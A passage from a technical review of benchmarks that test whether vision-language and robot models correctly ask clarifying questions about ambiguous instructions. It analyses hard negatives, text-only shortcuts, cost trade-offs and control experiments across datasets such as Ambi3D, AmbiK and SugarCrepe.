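- z(0.864) − z(0.663) = 1.10 − 0.42 = 0.68
- z(0.736) − z(0.170) = 0.63 + 0.95 = 1.59

The strong bias towards asking also disappeared, as the criterion rose from −0.76 to 0.16. If only the bias had changed and d′ had stayed at 0.68, a model that asked about only 17% of the clear questions would have caught about 39% of the ambiguous ones, instead of 73.6%.

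The next table shows the average share of questions that the three models handled appropriately. A model that always asked or listed would score 50%, because half the questions in each test set were ambiguous.

| Method | ClearVQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Prompt and steering | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Prompt, steering and classifier | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| Prompt and steering, given the correct labels | 92.0% | 83.3% |

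Adding steering to the prompt made the models ask more often but didn't make their responses more appropriate overall. When the correct label, instead of the classifier, determined the direction of steering (last row), the models handled 92% of the ClearVQA questions appropriately. They could therefore ask or answer as needed, and the main difficulty was determining which was needed.

The classifier was right about 77.2% of the ClearVQA questions and 93.8% of the AQuA questions. But wording may explain much of the AQuA result. A simple classifier that saw only the text of the question was right 59.2% of the time on ClearVQA and 83.7% on AQuA. In Jang and Kim's published examples, Level 1 questions tend to use a bare "it" or "this", while Level 2 questions tend to add a noun, as in "What is on this plate?" If that is typical, a classifier could do well on AQuA by learning this difference in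 wording.

In ClearVQA, by comparison, a question's style reveals little about its label, because the same process happened to write both the clear and the ambiguous questions. Jian and colleagues had a language model make clear questions ambiguous by removing or blurring details. Riedler and colleagues then had a student check 1,928 of the rewritten questions alongside their pictures. Only 51.6% were really ambiguous, while 32.8% were still clear, 5.9% were uncertain and 9.6% were too poor to judge. Riedler and colleagues took the clear half of their ClearVQA test from the questions that were still clear.

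The relabelling also matters for training. A model trained to ask about all 1,928 questions would learn to ask needlessly about a third of them. Only one person did the labelling, so the exact share is uncertain, but a few mistakes are unlikely to explain a share this large.

These clear questions look vague because a program was used to try to make them vague, but they aren't necessarily hard negatives. For example, "What is written on his hat?" is clear if only one man in the picture has a hat. In that case, the count rule would accept it too. Riedler and colleagues don't report how many objects of the relevant kind each picture contains, so we can't tell from the 66.3% whether models ask more when there are several.

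### Do models ask when they are unsure?

A needless question is easier to excuse if the model really was unsure. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, checked this with a game that people had already played. The speaker sees three grids of nine coloured squares and describes one, saying for example "Bottom left is bright pink." The listener has to choose the right grid. The grids are very different in some rounds and similar in others.

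The models played the listener. In the first run, they had to choose a grid, and the researchers sampled each answer five times. If four of the five answers agreed, the model's confidence was 80%. In the second run, the models could also ask a question when uncertain. The table covers 481 rounds.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the option to ask | 91% | 77% |
| Asked, easiest rounds | 6% | 26% |
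| Asked, hardest rounds | 17% | 24% |
| Correct in the first test, on rounds where it later asked | 71% | 78% |

GPT-5-mini asked more often when the grids were similar, and it tended to ask about rounds it found difficult. Qwen asked at about the same rate on easy and hard rounds. On these rounds, whether it asked was almost unrelated to whether it was wrong. The connection was weak on the full set of nearly 12,000 rounds, where Qwen had been right on 63% of the rounds it asked about, compared with 71% overall. A smaller Qwen model chose the right grid only 53% of the time and never asked on these rounds.

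Even GPT-5-mini had chosen the right grid in 71% of the rounds it later asked about. Some of those questions may still have been sensible, since a guess between two grids is right half the time. But its average confidence on those rounds was 96%, so it was rarely unsure which grid to choose.

Answering Qwen's questions didn't help either. One of the researchers replied to all 116 of them and judged that only 42% were relevant to the task. Many just asked which grid the speaker meant. After the replies, Qwen chose the right grid in 74% of those rounds, slightly less than the 78% it got without asking.

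The game is close to a test of hard negatives, because there are always three objects of the same kind and the description usually fits one. A model that followed the count rule would have asked a question in every round. No model asked in much more than a quarter of rounds, which is evidence against the count rule, at least when the model knows that the speaker is trying to single out one grid. But nobody labelled the individual descriptions as clear or ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the models asked needless questions. Some of the opening descriptions were probably unclear, because people chose correctly only 92% of the time even though they could talk to the speaker first.

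### Pairs of kitchen instructions

Outside Ambi3D, the best source of strict hard negatives for robots may be *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a dataset without pictures. It contains 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot, each with a list of the objects in the room. In one pair, the robot should make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in the first instruction and "a mug" in the second. The list includes a ceramic mug and a glass mug, so the first instruction is clear but the second is ambiguous.

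In 42% of the pairs, the ambiguity is about the user's preference, as with the mugs, and the robot should ask. In 42.5%, common sense should settle it, such as which appliance to use for toasting bread. The other 15.5% concern safety, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate. The researchers want a robot to ask less often in the common-sense and safety cases, since people would find most of those questions obvious.

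When a preference is about objects, the clear half of the pair is a hard negative in the strict sense, but a fairly easy one. The words "ceramic mug" appear in the list of objects, so a model can match the words without recognising the material or working out where anything is.

The researchers tested several methods for deciding when to ask. Three of them use conformal prediction, which works roughly like this:

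1. A language model proposes several possible next actions and the method gives each one a score.
2. The method keeps every action that scores above a threshold. It sets the threshold on 100 example tasks so that the correct action stays in the set as often as the designer requires.
3. If one action remains, the robot does it. If several remain, the robot asks.

A method should keep one action for "a ceramic mug" and two for "a mug". But most combinations of method and model either always asked for clarification or never did, whichever instruction in the pair they received. For ambiguous preferences about objects, the overlap between the actions kept and the correct ones was also below 20% for every combination.

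Ivanova and colleagues also report how often the set was larger for the ambiguous instruction than for its clear partner. The highest figure was 44%, for a method called LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B, and with GPT-4 the three methods reached only 15–20%. Even 44% isn't clearly better than chance, since the ambiguous instruction would have the larger set in up to half of the pairs if set size were unrelated to ambiguity. The models are also old, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3, so these results are better evidence about the methods than about what current models can do.

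### What a needless question costs

A robot can always avoid needless questions by asking less, but then it will miss more ambiguous instructions. Which mistake matters more depends on the costs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, makes these explicit with a table of penalties:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

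Here, acting on an ambiguous instruction is as bad as asking five needless questions. The numbers are a matter of preference, and whoever runs the robot can change them.

We can apply the first two columns to the rates that Riedler and colleagues found. Suppose that a share p of the instructions are ambiguous and the rest are clear. If the robot asks about a share H of the ambiguous ones and F of the clear ones, and otherwise acts, the average penalty is

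5 × p × (1 − H) + 1 × (1 − p) × F

Ivanova and colleagues cite estimates that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. These figures give a rough idea of how many instructions are ambiguous, though they don't measure it directly. The 50% column matches a typical balanced benchmark.

| Strategy | 4% ambiguous | 11% ambiguous | 50% ambiguous |
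|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0.20 | 0.55 | 2.50 |
| Always ask | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Prompt, steering and classifier | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

On the balanced benchmark, always asking is the best strategy. When 11% of instructions are ambiguous, the version with the classifier is clearly the best, and at 4% it does about as well as never asking. So a system that looks good on a test where half the instructions are ambiguous could be annoying in a home where few are. The rates come from questions about photographs, and a real robot's would differ, but the same reversal would happen with many other rates.

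Derner's own system, CATWAY, estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. If refusing isn't the cheapest option, it executes the instruction only when

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous, the system has to be more than 5/6 sure that it is clear. Derner tested this with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a reasoning step, for six configurations in total. The models received written descriptions of the scene, and no robot carried out the instructions.

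### Ten votes for "clear" and still a question

The most striking needless questions came from a simpler version of CATWAY. It asks the model ten times whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and uses only the votes. Ten votes out of ten for "clear" don't make it certain that the instruction is clear, so the system adds a small number ν to each of the four counts. After a unanimous vote for "clear", the probabilities are

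P(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and ν / (10 + 4ν) for each of the others

Putting these into the rule above gives 10 + ν > 25ν, so the system executes only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417. Derner set ν separately for each configuration, using household instructions with known labels. A model whose unanimous votes were often wrong got a higher ν.

For Gemma without reasoning, ν was 0.447. After a unanimous vote for "clear", the expected penalty was 1.06 for executing and 1.00 for asking, so the system asked. Haiku without reasoning was also above the limit, with a ν of 0.562. Neither configuration executed a clear instruction in any test. GPT-6 Luna without reasoning had a ν of 0.398, just below the limit, and executed after unanimous votes.

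This caution was defensible for household instructions, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. It made no sense in two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, where all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right. The system still asked about all 42 instructions, entirely because of its threshold for asking. A researcher who saw only the questions might conclude that Gemma couldn't tell clear instructions from ambiguous ones.

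The full version of CATWAY avoids this by also having the model rate the ambiguity, infeasibility and risk of each instruction from 0 to 1. It then learns from the labelled household instructions how to combine these ratings with the votes. Gemma's average penalty in the new settings fell from 0.271 to 0.028. Simply asking Gemma whether to execute, ask or refuse gave a penalty of 0.094.

CATWAY still asks needless questions. On the household test, it executed 72% of the clear instructions, averaged over the six configurations, whereas the models executed 92% when prompted directly. But its average penalty was a third as large (0.28 compared with 0.83), because it made fewer of the more heavily penalised mistakes. This comparison favours CATWAY, which had 432 labelled instructions to learn from and was designed to minimise this penalty. The direct prompt had no examples and didn't mention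 the penalties.

Of the 361 clear household instructions, 171 are strict hard negatives. Derner took these from AmbiK's preference pairs, keeping only pairs in which several objects in view would lead to different actions. Derner left out pairs that differed only in interchangeable tableware, reasoning that a sensible assistant would just pick one. The remaining household instructions come from a safety benchmark and are clear but not strict hard negatives. The clear instructions for the factory cell and the delivery robot probably include hard negatives too, since each is paired with an ambiguous one, such as "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a cell with three types of bolt.

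The household test has 87 of the hard negatives and 96 other clear instructions, so the method used earlier for Ambi3D gives limits on the missing score. When asked directly, the models must have executed at least 83% of the hard negatives on average, so they usually acted even when the written list had several objects of the same kind. For CATWAY, the lower limit is only 41%, so many of the hard negatives may have led to needless questions.

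## Does a pass prove understanding, and does a failure prove a shortcut?

The score alone can't prove either understanding or a shortcut. A model can pass hard negatives because their wording reveals the answer, and a model that checks every chair in the scene can fail them because it misjudges one. Passing after training on hard negatives doesn't prove understanding either, since a model can learn to recognise the test items instead of checking what they describe.

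### Passing without looking at the room

Human experts wrote Ambi3D's hard negatives, while GPT-4o wrote most of the ambiguous instructions and was often told to leave out distinguishing details. So "Please pass me the cup" and "Please give me the teal storage box on the cabinet" differ in author and in the use of a qualifier, as well as in clarity. A model trained on such examples could learn to label an instruction "clear" because it has a concrete qualifier or because its wording sounds human.

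We can estimate how far this could go. Suppose a program recognises the 7,522 commands that GPT-4o wrote to be ambiguous, calls those ambiguous and calls everything else clear. If all of these commands really are ambiguous, it scores

(7,522 + 10,480) / 22,081 = 81.5%

on the whole benchmark, and it gets every hard negative right without any information about the rooms. The fine-tuned versions of existing models scored 76.9–82.8% on the test scenes. If 500 of the commands turned out to be clear, the program would still score 77%. A cruder program, which calls the experts' instructions clear and all of GPT-4o's ambiguous, would score about 65% if 4,560 of the experts' instructions are confirmed hard negatives.

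No tested model would recognise the sources this well, and there is no evidence that any of them relies on recognising them. GPT-4o also wrote the commands based on ScanQA, many of which are clear, so GPT-4o's style isn't a reliable sign of ambiguity. But the ScanQA prompt and the prompt for instance ambiguity encouraged different wording. An example in the ScanQA prompt asks for "the pair of glasses from the small table", which includes the location, while the prompt for instance ambiguity forbids that kind of detail.

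The obvious check is to fine-tune a model on the instructions and labels without the images, but Ding and colleagues don't report doing this. Their only text-only result, 54.0%, comes from a model not trained on Ambi3D, so it doesn't show what a model could learn from the wording.

The two tests can produce very different results. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* tested a language model that never sees an image. Before training, the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, which is about videos of indoor scenes, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers chose questions that need an image. Both scores are close to guessing. The researchers then trained the model on four-fifths of each benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until it had answered every question. Its score rose to 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only to 29.5%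 on MMStar. VSI-Bench has patterns that a model can learn. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2".

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model the same patterns. Training on 10,000 similar questions raised the VSI-Bench score of LLaVA-Video, which Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned, by 20.4 points. Without the video, the gain was 18.8 points. Someone who saw only the first figure could easily think the model had become much better at understanding rooms.

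On Ambi3D's test set, always giving the same answer scores about 50%. If a fine-tuned text-only model stayed close to that, models that score around 80% would have to be using information about the rooms. If the text-only model also reached about 80%, a pass on the hard negatives would be very weak evidence that a model had looked for the right object. A score such as 65% would mean that the wording of some instructions reveals the answer, and the designers could find out which ones by comparing the text-only model's accuracy on the hard negatives with its accuracy on qualified but ambiguous instructions.

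Text-only success could also come from general knowledge. Living rooms usually have several chairs, and kitchens usually have one fridge, so a model can make a sensible guess about "the chair" and "the fridge" without seeing either room. Such a guess relies on what homes are usually like rather than on a quirk of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model can check what is in a particular room.

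### The precedent of SugarCrepe

Benchmarks that match pictures with captions have already had this problem. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked at tests in which a model sees a picture and chooses between a true caption and a slightly altered false one. Simple programs had written most of the false captions, and many read oddly. For example, such a program might change "water" to "soda" in the caption "Two adult bears play fight in the water".

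Two models that couldn't see the pictures scored the captions in ten benchmark tasks. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher score beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP on nine of the ten tasks. A model could therefore top these benchmarks by noticing which caption sounded wrong.

SugarCrepe was their repair, and it had three stages:

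1. ChatGPT wrote new false captions, with instructions to make them sensible and grammatical.
2. People looked at the pictures and removed any "false" captions that were actually true.
3. For each pair of captions, the researchers calculated how much better the true one scored on plausibility and on grammar. They then discarded pairs until every advantage for a true caption had an equal advantage for a false caption elsewhere in the set.

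After this, the better-sounding caption was the correct one about half the time. On the 7,512 remaining examples, Vera scored 49–50% and the grammar checker exactly 50%.

The repair worked against those two models but not against others. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) gave an image-captioning model SugarCrepe's captions without the pictures. It averaged 82.4%, while a standard version of CLIP that did see the pictures averaged 72.9%. The captioning model had already scored 79.0% before extra training on captions from the same source as the true ones, so most of its score didn't depend on knowing those writers' style.

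In some cases, length was enough to identify the true caption. ChatGPT made one kind of false caption by adding an object to a true one. Longer sentences tend to have a lower total probability under a language model, so choosing the more probable caption was right for 92.0% of these pairs. The same method was right for only 46.3% of pairs in which ChatGPT had replaced an object.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested two models from the same family as the grammar checker used in the repair. These averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, compared with 52.7% for the checker itself and 79.5% for an unrelated language model. Removing the cues that one model can detect therefore leaves in place any cues it missed. Ambi3D's check for differences in length has the same limit.

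A repair based on text also leaves easy pictures in the benchmark, so a false caption can sound natural and still be easy to reject. *ConMe* (2024) criticises SugarCrepe for this and reports that LLaVA-1.5, a fairly small model, chose correctly for 95.6% of the captions with a replaced object.

SugarCrepe is a close parallel because people wrote the captions in one class and a language model wrote those in the other. The risk is probably lower for Ambi3D, which presents one instruction at a time, so a model can't compare two side by side and pick the one that sounds more human, as it can in SugarCrepe. However, the fine-tuned models could learn the difference from 19,950 labelled instructions, whereas the blind models that beat the older caption benchmarks had no training on them.

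### Failing for an honest reason

A false alarm on "dust the chair by the window" looks like a result of the count rule, but the model may not have detected the chair by the window. It would then have three chairs to consider, none of which fits the instruction, and a clarifying question would be reasonable. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that AmbiVer can't recover when its detector misses an object.

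The opposite error is to count one chair several times, as AmbiVer seems to have done without the step that merges repeated views.

Models also misjudge where things are. Suppose a model applies the right rule, calling the instruction clear if exactly one chair is by the window, but misjudges each chair with probability e. With n chairs, one of them really by the window, and independent mistakes, it calls the instruction clear with probability

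(1 − e)ⁿ + (n − 1) × e² × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻²

The first part covers the case in which the model judges every chair correctly. The second covers two offsetting mistakes, in which it rejects the right chair and accepts one wrong one. If e is 10% and there are four chairs, the result is 68%, so the model would raise a false alarm on almost a third of such hard negatives even without using a shortcut.

Models can fail even tests designed around language for visual reasons. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) cites earlier work showing that models can fail Winoground because the objects are small or out of focus. The gains from outlining the target in MIMO-Bench suggest a similar problem.

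Some models do badly on clear items of every kind. Zhao and colleagues found that a 3D LLM called SceneCOT responded correctly to only 30.8% of ordinary answerable questions before they trained it. If such a model failed most hard negatives, we would need to see its score on ordinary clear instructions before attributing the failures to the extra objects.

### When "near" is ambiguous and "by" is not

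The label may also be open to dispute. Ding and colleagues use "the chair by the window" to illustrate a unique qualifier, but the prompt for the tested models lists "near", "behind" and "left of" among terms that depend on the observer's position. In everyday speech, "by the window" and "near the window" mean almost the same thing, so a model that applied the list literally could call the hard negative ambiguous with some justification.

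In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) changed "by" to "near" in 394 captions, such as "road by building", on the assumption that the meaning stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable when a caption only has to be true of a picture, but riskier when the phrase has to single out an object, because "near" can cover a wider area. For example, a chair two metres from the window might be near it without being by it.

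The prompt's reason for including "near" is also odd. Walking around a room can change which side of the table a chair appears to be on, but it doesn't change the distance between them. "Near" and "by" are uncertain because neither specifies how close is close enough. Ding and colleagues give this reason for labelling "Move the chair near the table" ambiguous.

Their best reply is that the label belongs to an instruction in a particular room, not to a preposition. If one chair touches the windowsill and the others are across the room, "by the window" is clear, and so is "near the window". If two chairs stand beside the table, "near the table" is ambiguous. These two labels don't contradict each other. Three annotators had to agree on each item after looking at its scene, which should have removed most rooms where the distance was debatable. The prompt also says that a spatial phrase is ambiguous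 when it matches several targets, so a careful reader wouldn't object to every use of "near".

This is a good answer to the objection that the labels are wrong. It doesn't fully show that the test is fair, because the annotators worked from a detailed manual, while the models were given a few lines that single out "near". Three people following the same manual could also agree on a distinction that most people wouldn't make.

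Sorting the false alarms by preposition would show how much the choice of preposition matters. If a model rejects "the chair by the window" far more often than "the box on the cabinet" in rooms with similar numbers of objects, the wording of the prompt or the vagueness of "by" is a likely cause. Running the model again with "near" removed from the prompt's list would help separate the two causes.

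### Does training on hard negatives help?

Training on hard negatives improves scores on similar ones, but some of the improvement can be illusory. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP on captions with replaced words. On an older kind of test, its accuracy with replaced words rose from 77.1% to 94.5%, almost the human score of 95.3%. On SugarCrepe, where the false captions sound natural, it rose only from 84.8% to 88.3%. For swapped words, the gain was 26 points on the older kind of test but only 5 on SugarCrepe. The model seems to have learned largely to spot oddities in the false captions.

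Kamath and colleagues looked for a different side effect. They added a hard positive to each picture, a slightly reworded caption that is still true. For a picture captioned "brown grass", "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive. A model that understands the captions should score both true captions above the false one. The table gives the results for captions with a replaced word or phrase. The last column shows brittleness, their term for the share of pictures for which only one of the true captions scored above the false one.

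| Model | Original caption beats the false one | Both true captions beat it | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Their model, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Their model, hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
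| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

DAC-LLM was trained with hard negatives and scored 26 points higher than CLIP on the usual measure. Its lead was only 2 points when a harmless rewording of the true caption also had to score higher than the false caption. On average, DAC-LLM scored the reworded true captions slightly lower than the false ones.

Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Every edited caption in it is false, so the model can reduce its errors by learning to detect edits, without learning which edits change the meaning. They say brittleness increased in almost all cases, which is a little strong. They tested seven models, all trained by other researchers, on two kinds of edit, and brittleness was higher than CLIP's in 10 of the 14 comparisons. Most of the seven also did better than CLIP when both true captions had to outscore the false one, so the training usually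 helped, though by much less than it appeared to.

Adding hard positives to the training gave the best result in the table for getting both true captions right. But a model trained only on swapped phrases didn't become much better at handling replaced words, or vice versa.

Newer results show that training with hard negatives can lower accuracy but doesn't always. Peleg and colleagues tested models on SugarCrepe++, which also has two true captions for each picture. On examples with replaced words, CLIP got 69.5% right and DAC-LLM only 53.7%, although DAC-LLM was 9 points ahead on the original SugarCrepe. NegCLIP, a simpler method that also uses hard negatives, did slightly better than CLIP with replaced words and 11 points better with swapped ones.

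Their own method, CLIC, puts two unrelated pictures side by side and trains on four true captions and one false one, made by swapping a word from one picture's description with a word from the other's. The best version reached 76.0% on replaced words and 61.5% on swapped words, where CLIP scored 45.7%. Its Winoground group score rose only from 8.7% to 10.7%, or about eight more examples out of 400.

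For instructions, the danger is the opposite, because a hard-negative instruction is clear. Training on too many could teach a robot the combined rule, so that it stops asking whenever it detects a qualifier. The training data therefore need instructions that are qualified but ambiguous, just as caption training needs hard positives. Many of the instructions of this kind in Ambi3D contain telltale words like "nice" or "to the left of". The ambiguity would be harder to recognise from the wording in instructions such as "dust the green chair", given in a room with two green chairs.

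Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that mixed training can work in 3D scenes. They trained SceneCOT on 1,650 questions, some answerable and some not. Its rate of correct responses rose from 20.4% to 59.2% on questions with a qualifier that still fitted several objects, and from 30.8% to 79.2% on answerable questions, so the model didn't learn to question everything. A further training stage, which rewarded appropriate responses, raised the first rate to 65.8% and left the second at about 79%.

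In the same study, SceneCOT scored only 25.0% on the questions with an insufficient qualifier when it was trained on all 8,251 questions instead of 1,650. Another model, GPT4Scene, improved from 7.7% to just 14.3% when trained on the 1,650 questions. The same programs built the training and test questions, so part of SceneCOT's gain could come from familiar wording.

An alternative is to keep the data and change how much each example counts, as Ma and colleagues did with Chat-Scene. They weight each word of a training answer by

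w = log p(text only) / log p(model)

where the two probabilities are those that a text-only model and the model in training give to the correct word. If both give it 50%, the weight is 1. If the text-only model gives it only 10%, the weight rises to 3.3, and if the text-only model gives it 90%, the weight falls to 0.15. Applied to Ambi3D, this would make the model learn mostly from instructions whose wording doesn't reveal the label.

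On the ScanQA questions that remained after the filter used for Real-3DQA, the method raised LEO's score from 6.1% to 13.9%, though the filter again makes the ordinary version look worse than it is. LEO's score dropped by only one point on the full ScanQA test.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

A fine-tuned text-only model should come first because it is quick to run. The cross-validated test described above took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions on one high-end processor, so Ambi3D would probably take a few hours. A high score would show that the wording contains the answer, but not that models given images rely on it. To test that, the designers could show a fine-tuned model the wrong room. If its answers hardly change, it isn't using the room.

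If a text-only model scores high, researchers could remove the instructions it answers most easily and see whether images then matter more. Because removing any questions can change the scores, they should also remove the same number at random from the full benchmark for comparison. On VSI-Bench, a fine-tuned model scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it. Filtering out guessable questions raised that gap to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4.

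The next control is to have one author write all the classes. Either experts could write the ambiguous instructions as well as the hard negatives, using the same kinds of qualifier in both, or GPT-4o could write everything, if given the objects' colours and positions. If models trained on the new instructions did much worse on hard negatives, the difference between authors had probably been helping them. If their scores stayed about the same, differences in style between authors weren't the explanation, although one author's habits can still differ between classes.

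A quicker version needs no retraining. GPT-4o could reword the experts' hard negatives, and people could check that the meaning is unchanged. If a fine-tuned model relies on human-sounding language, it would then raise more false alarms. The test should also include reworded versions of ordinary clear instructions, because a model that is sensitive to any rewording would get worse on those too.

Using the same sentence in two scenes rules out wording as an explanation. The designers could make two copies of the example room and add a fifth chair to each, by the window in one copy and in the corner in the other. "Dust the chair by the window" is ambiguous in the first copy and clear in the second. Both copies have five chairs, so a model that uses only the words, the number of chairs or both must give the same answer twice and get one wrong. A model that checks each chair's position with a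 10% error rate would get both right about 54% of the time.

Both copies of a room need an added chair because editing leaves traces. If only the ambiguous rooms had an added chair, a model could learn to look for signs of editing. Udandarao and colleagues found that models could easily tell computer-generated pictures from real ones in some caption benchmarks.

Adding or removing distractors tests the count rule more directly. The designers keep one chair by the window and vary the number of chairs elsewhere, so "dust the chair by the window" is always unambiguous. The table gives the expected accuracy for several kinds of model.

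| Model | 1 chair | 2 chairs | 4 chairs | 12 chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect referent check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Referent check, misjudging 10% of chairs | 90% | 82% | 68% | 32% |
| Count rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Count rule, missing 10% of chairs | 100% | 19% | under 1% | 0% |
| Always asks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A sudden drop in accuracy when the second chair appears points to the count rule, while a gradual decline points to mistakes about individual chairs. Low accuracy with only one chair points to general caution or a problem with the phrase "by the window". If accuracy stays the same regardless of the number of chairs, the model could be checking them perfectly, but it could also be reacting only to the wording or never asking, so this test works best alongside the pair of rooms.

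Finally, the designers can replace the images with an accurate list of the objects. *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (2025) similarly compares written descriptions of a scene with images, 3D scans and combinations of them. Huang and colleagues also gave some models the locations and attributes of objects as text instead of a scan.

The list should come in two versions. One gives coordinates for each chair and the window, so the model has to work out which chair is near the window. The other states the relation, as in "chair 1, green, by the window". If a model fails with images but passes with coordinates, it had trouble seeing or counting the objects. If it passes only when the relation is written out, it can't judge the distances reliably, or it interprets "by" differently. If it still responds "Which chair?" when the list names only one chair by the window, poor vision can't be the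 reason. The cause could still be the count rule or general caution. A list with just that one chair would help tell them apart, because a model using the count rule would no longer give that response.
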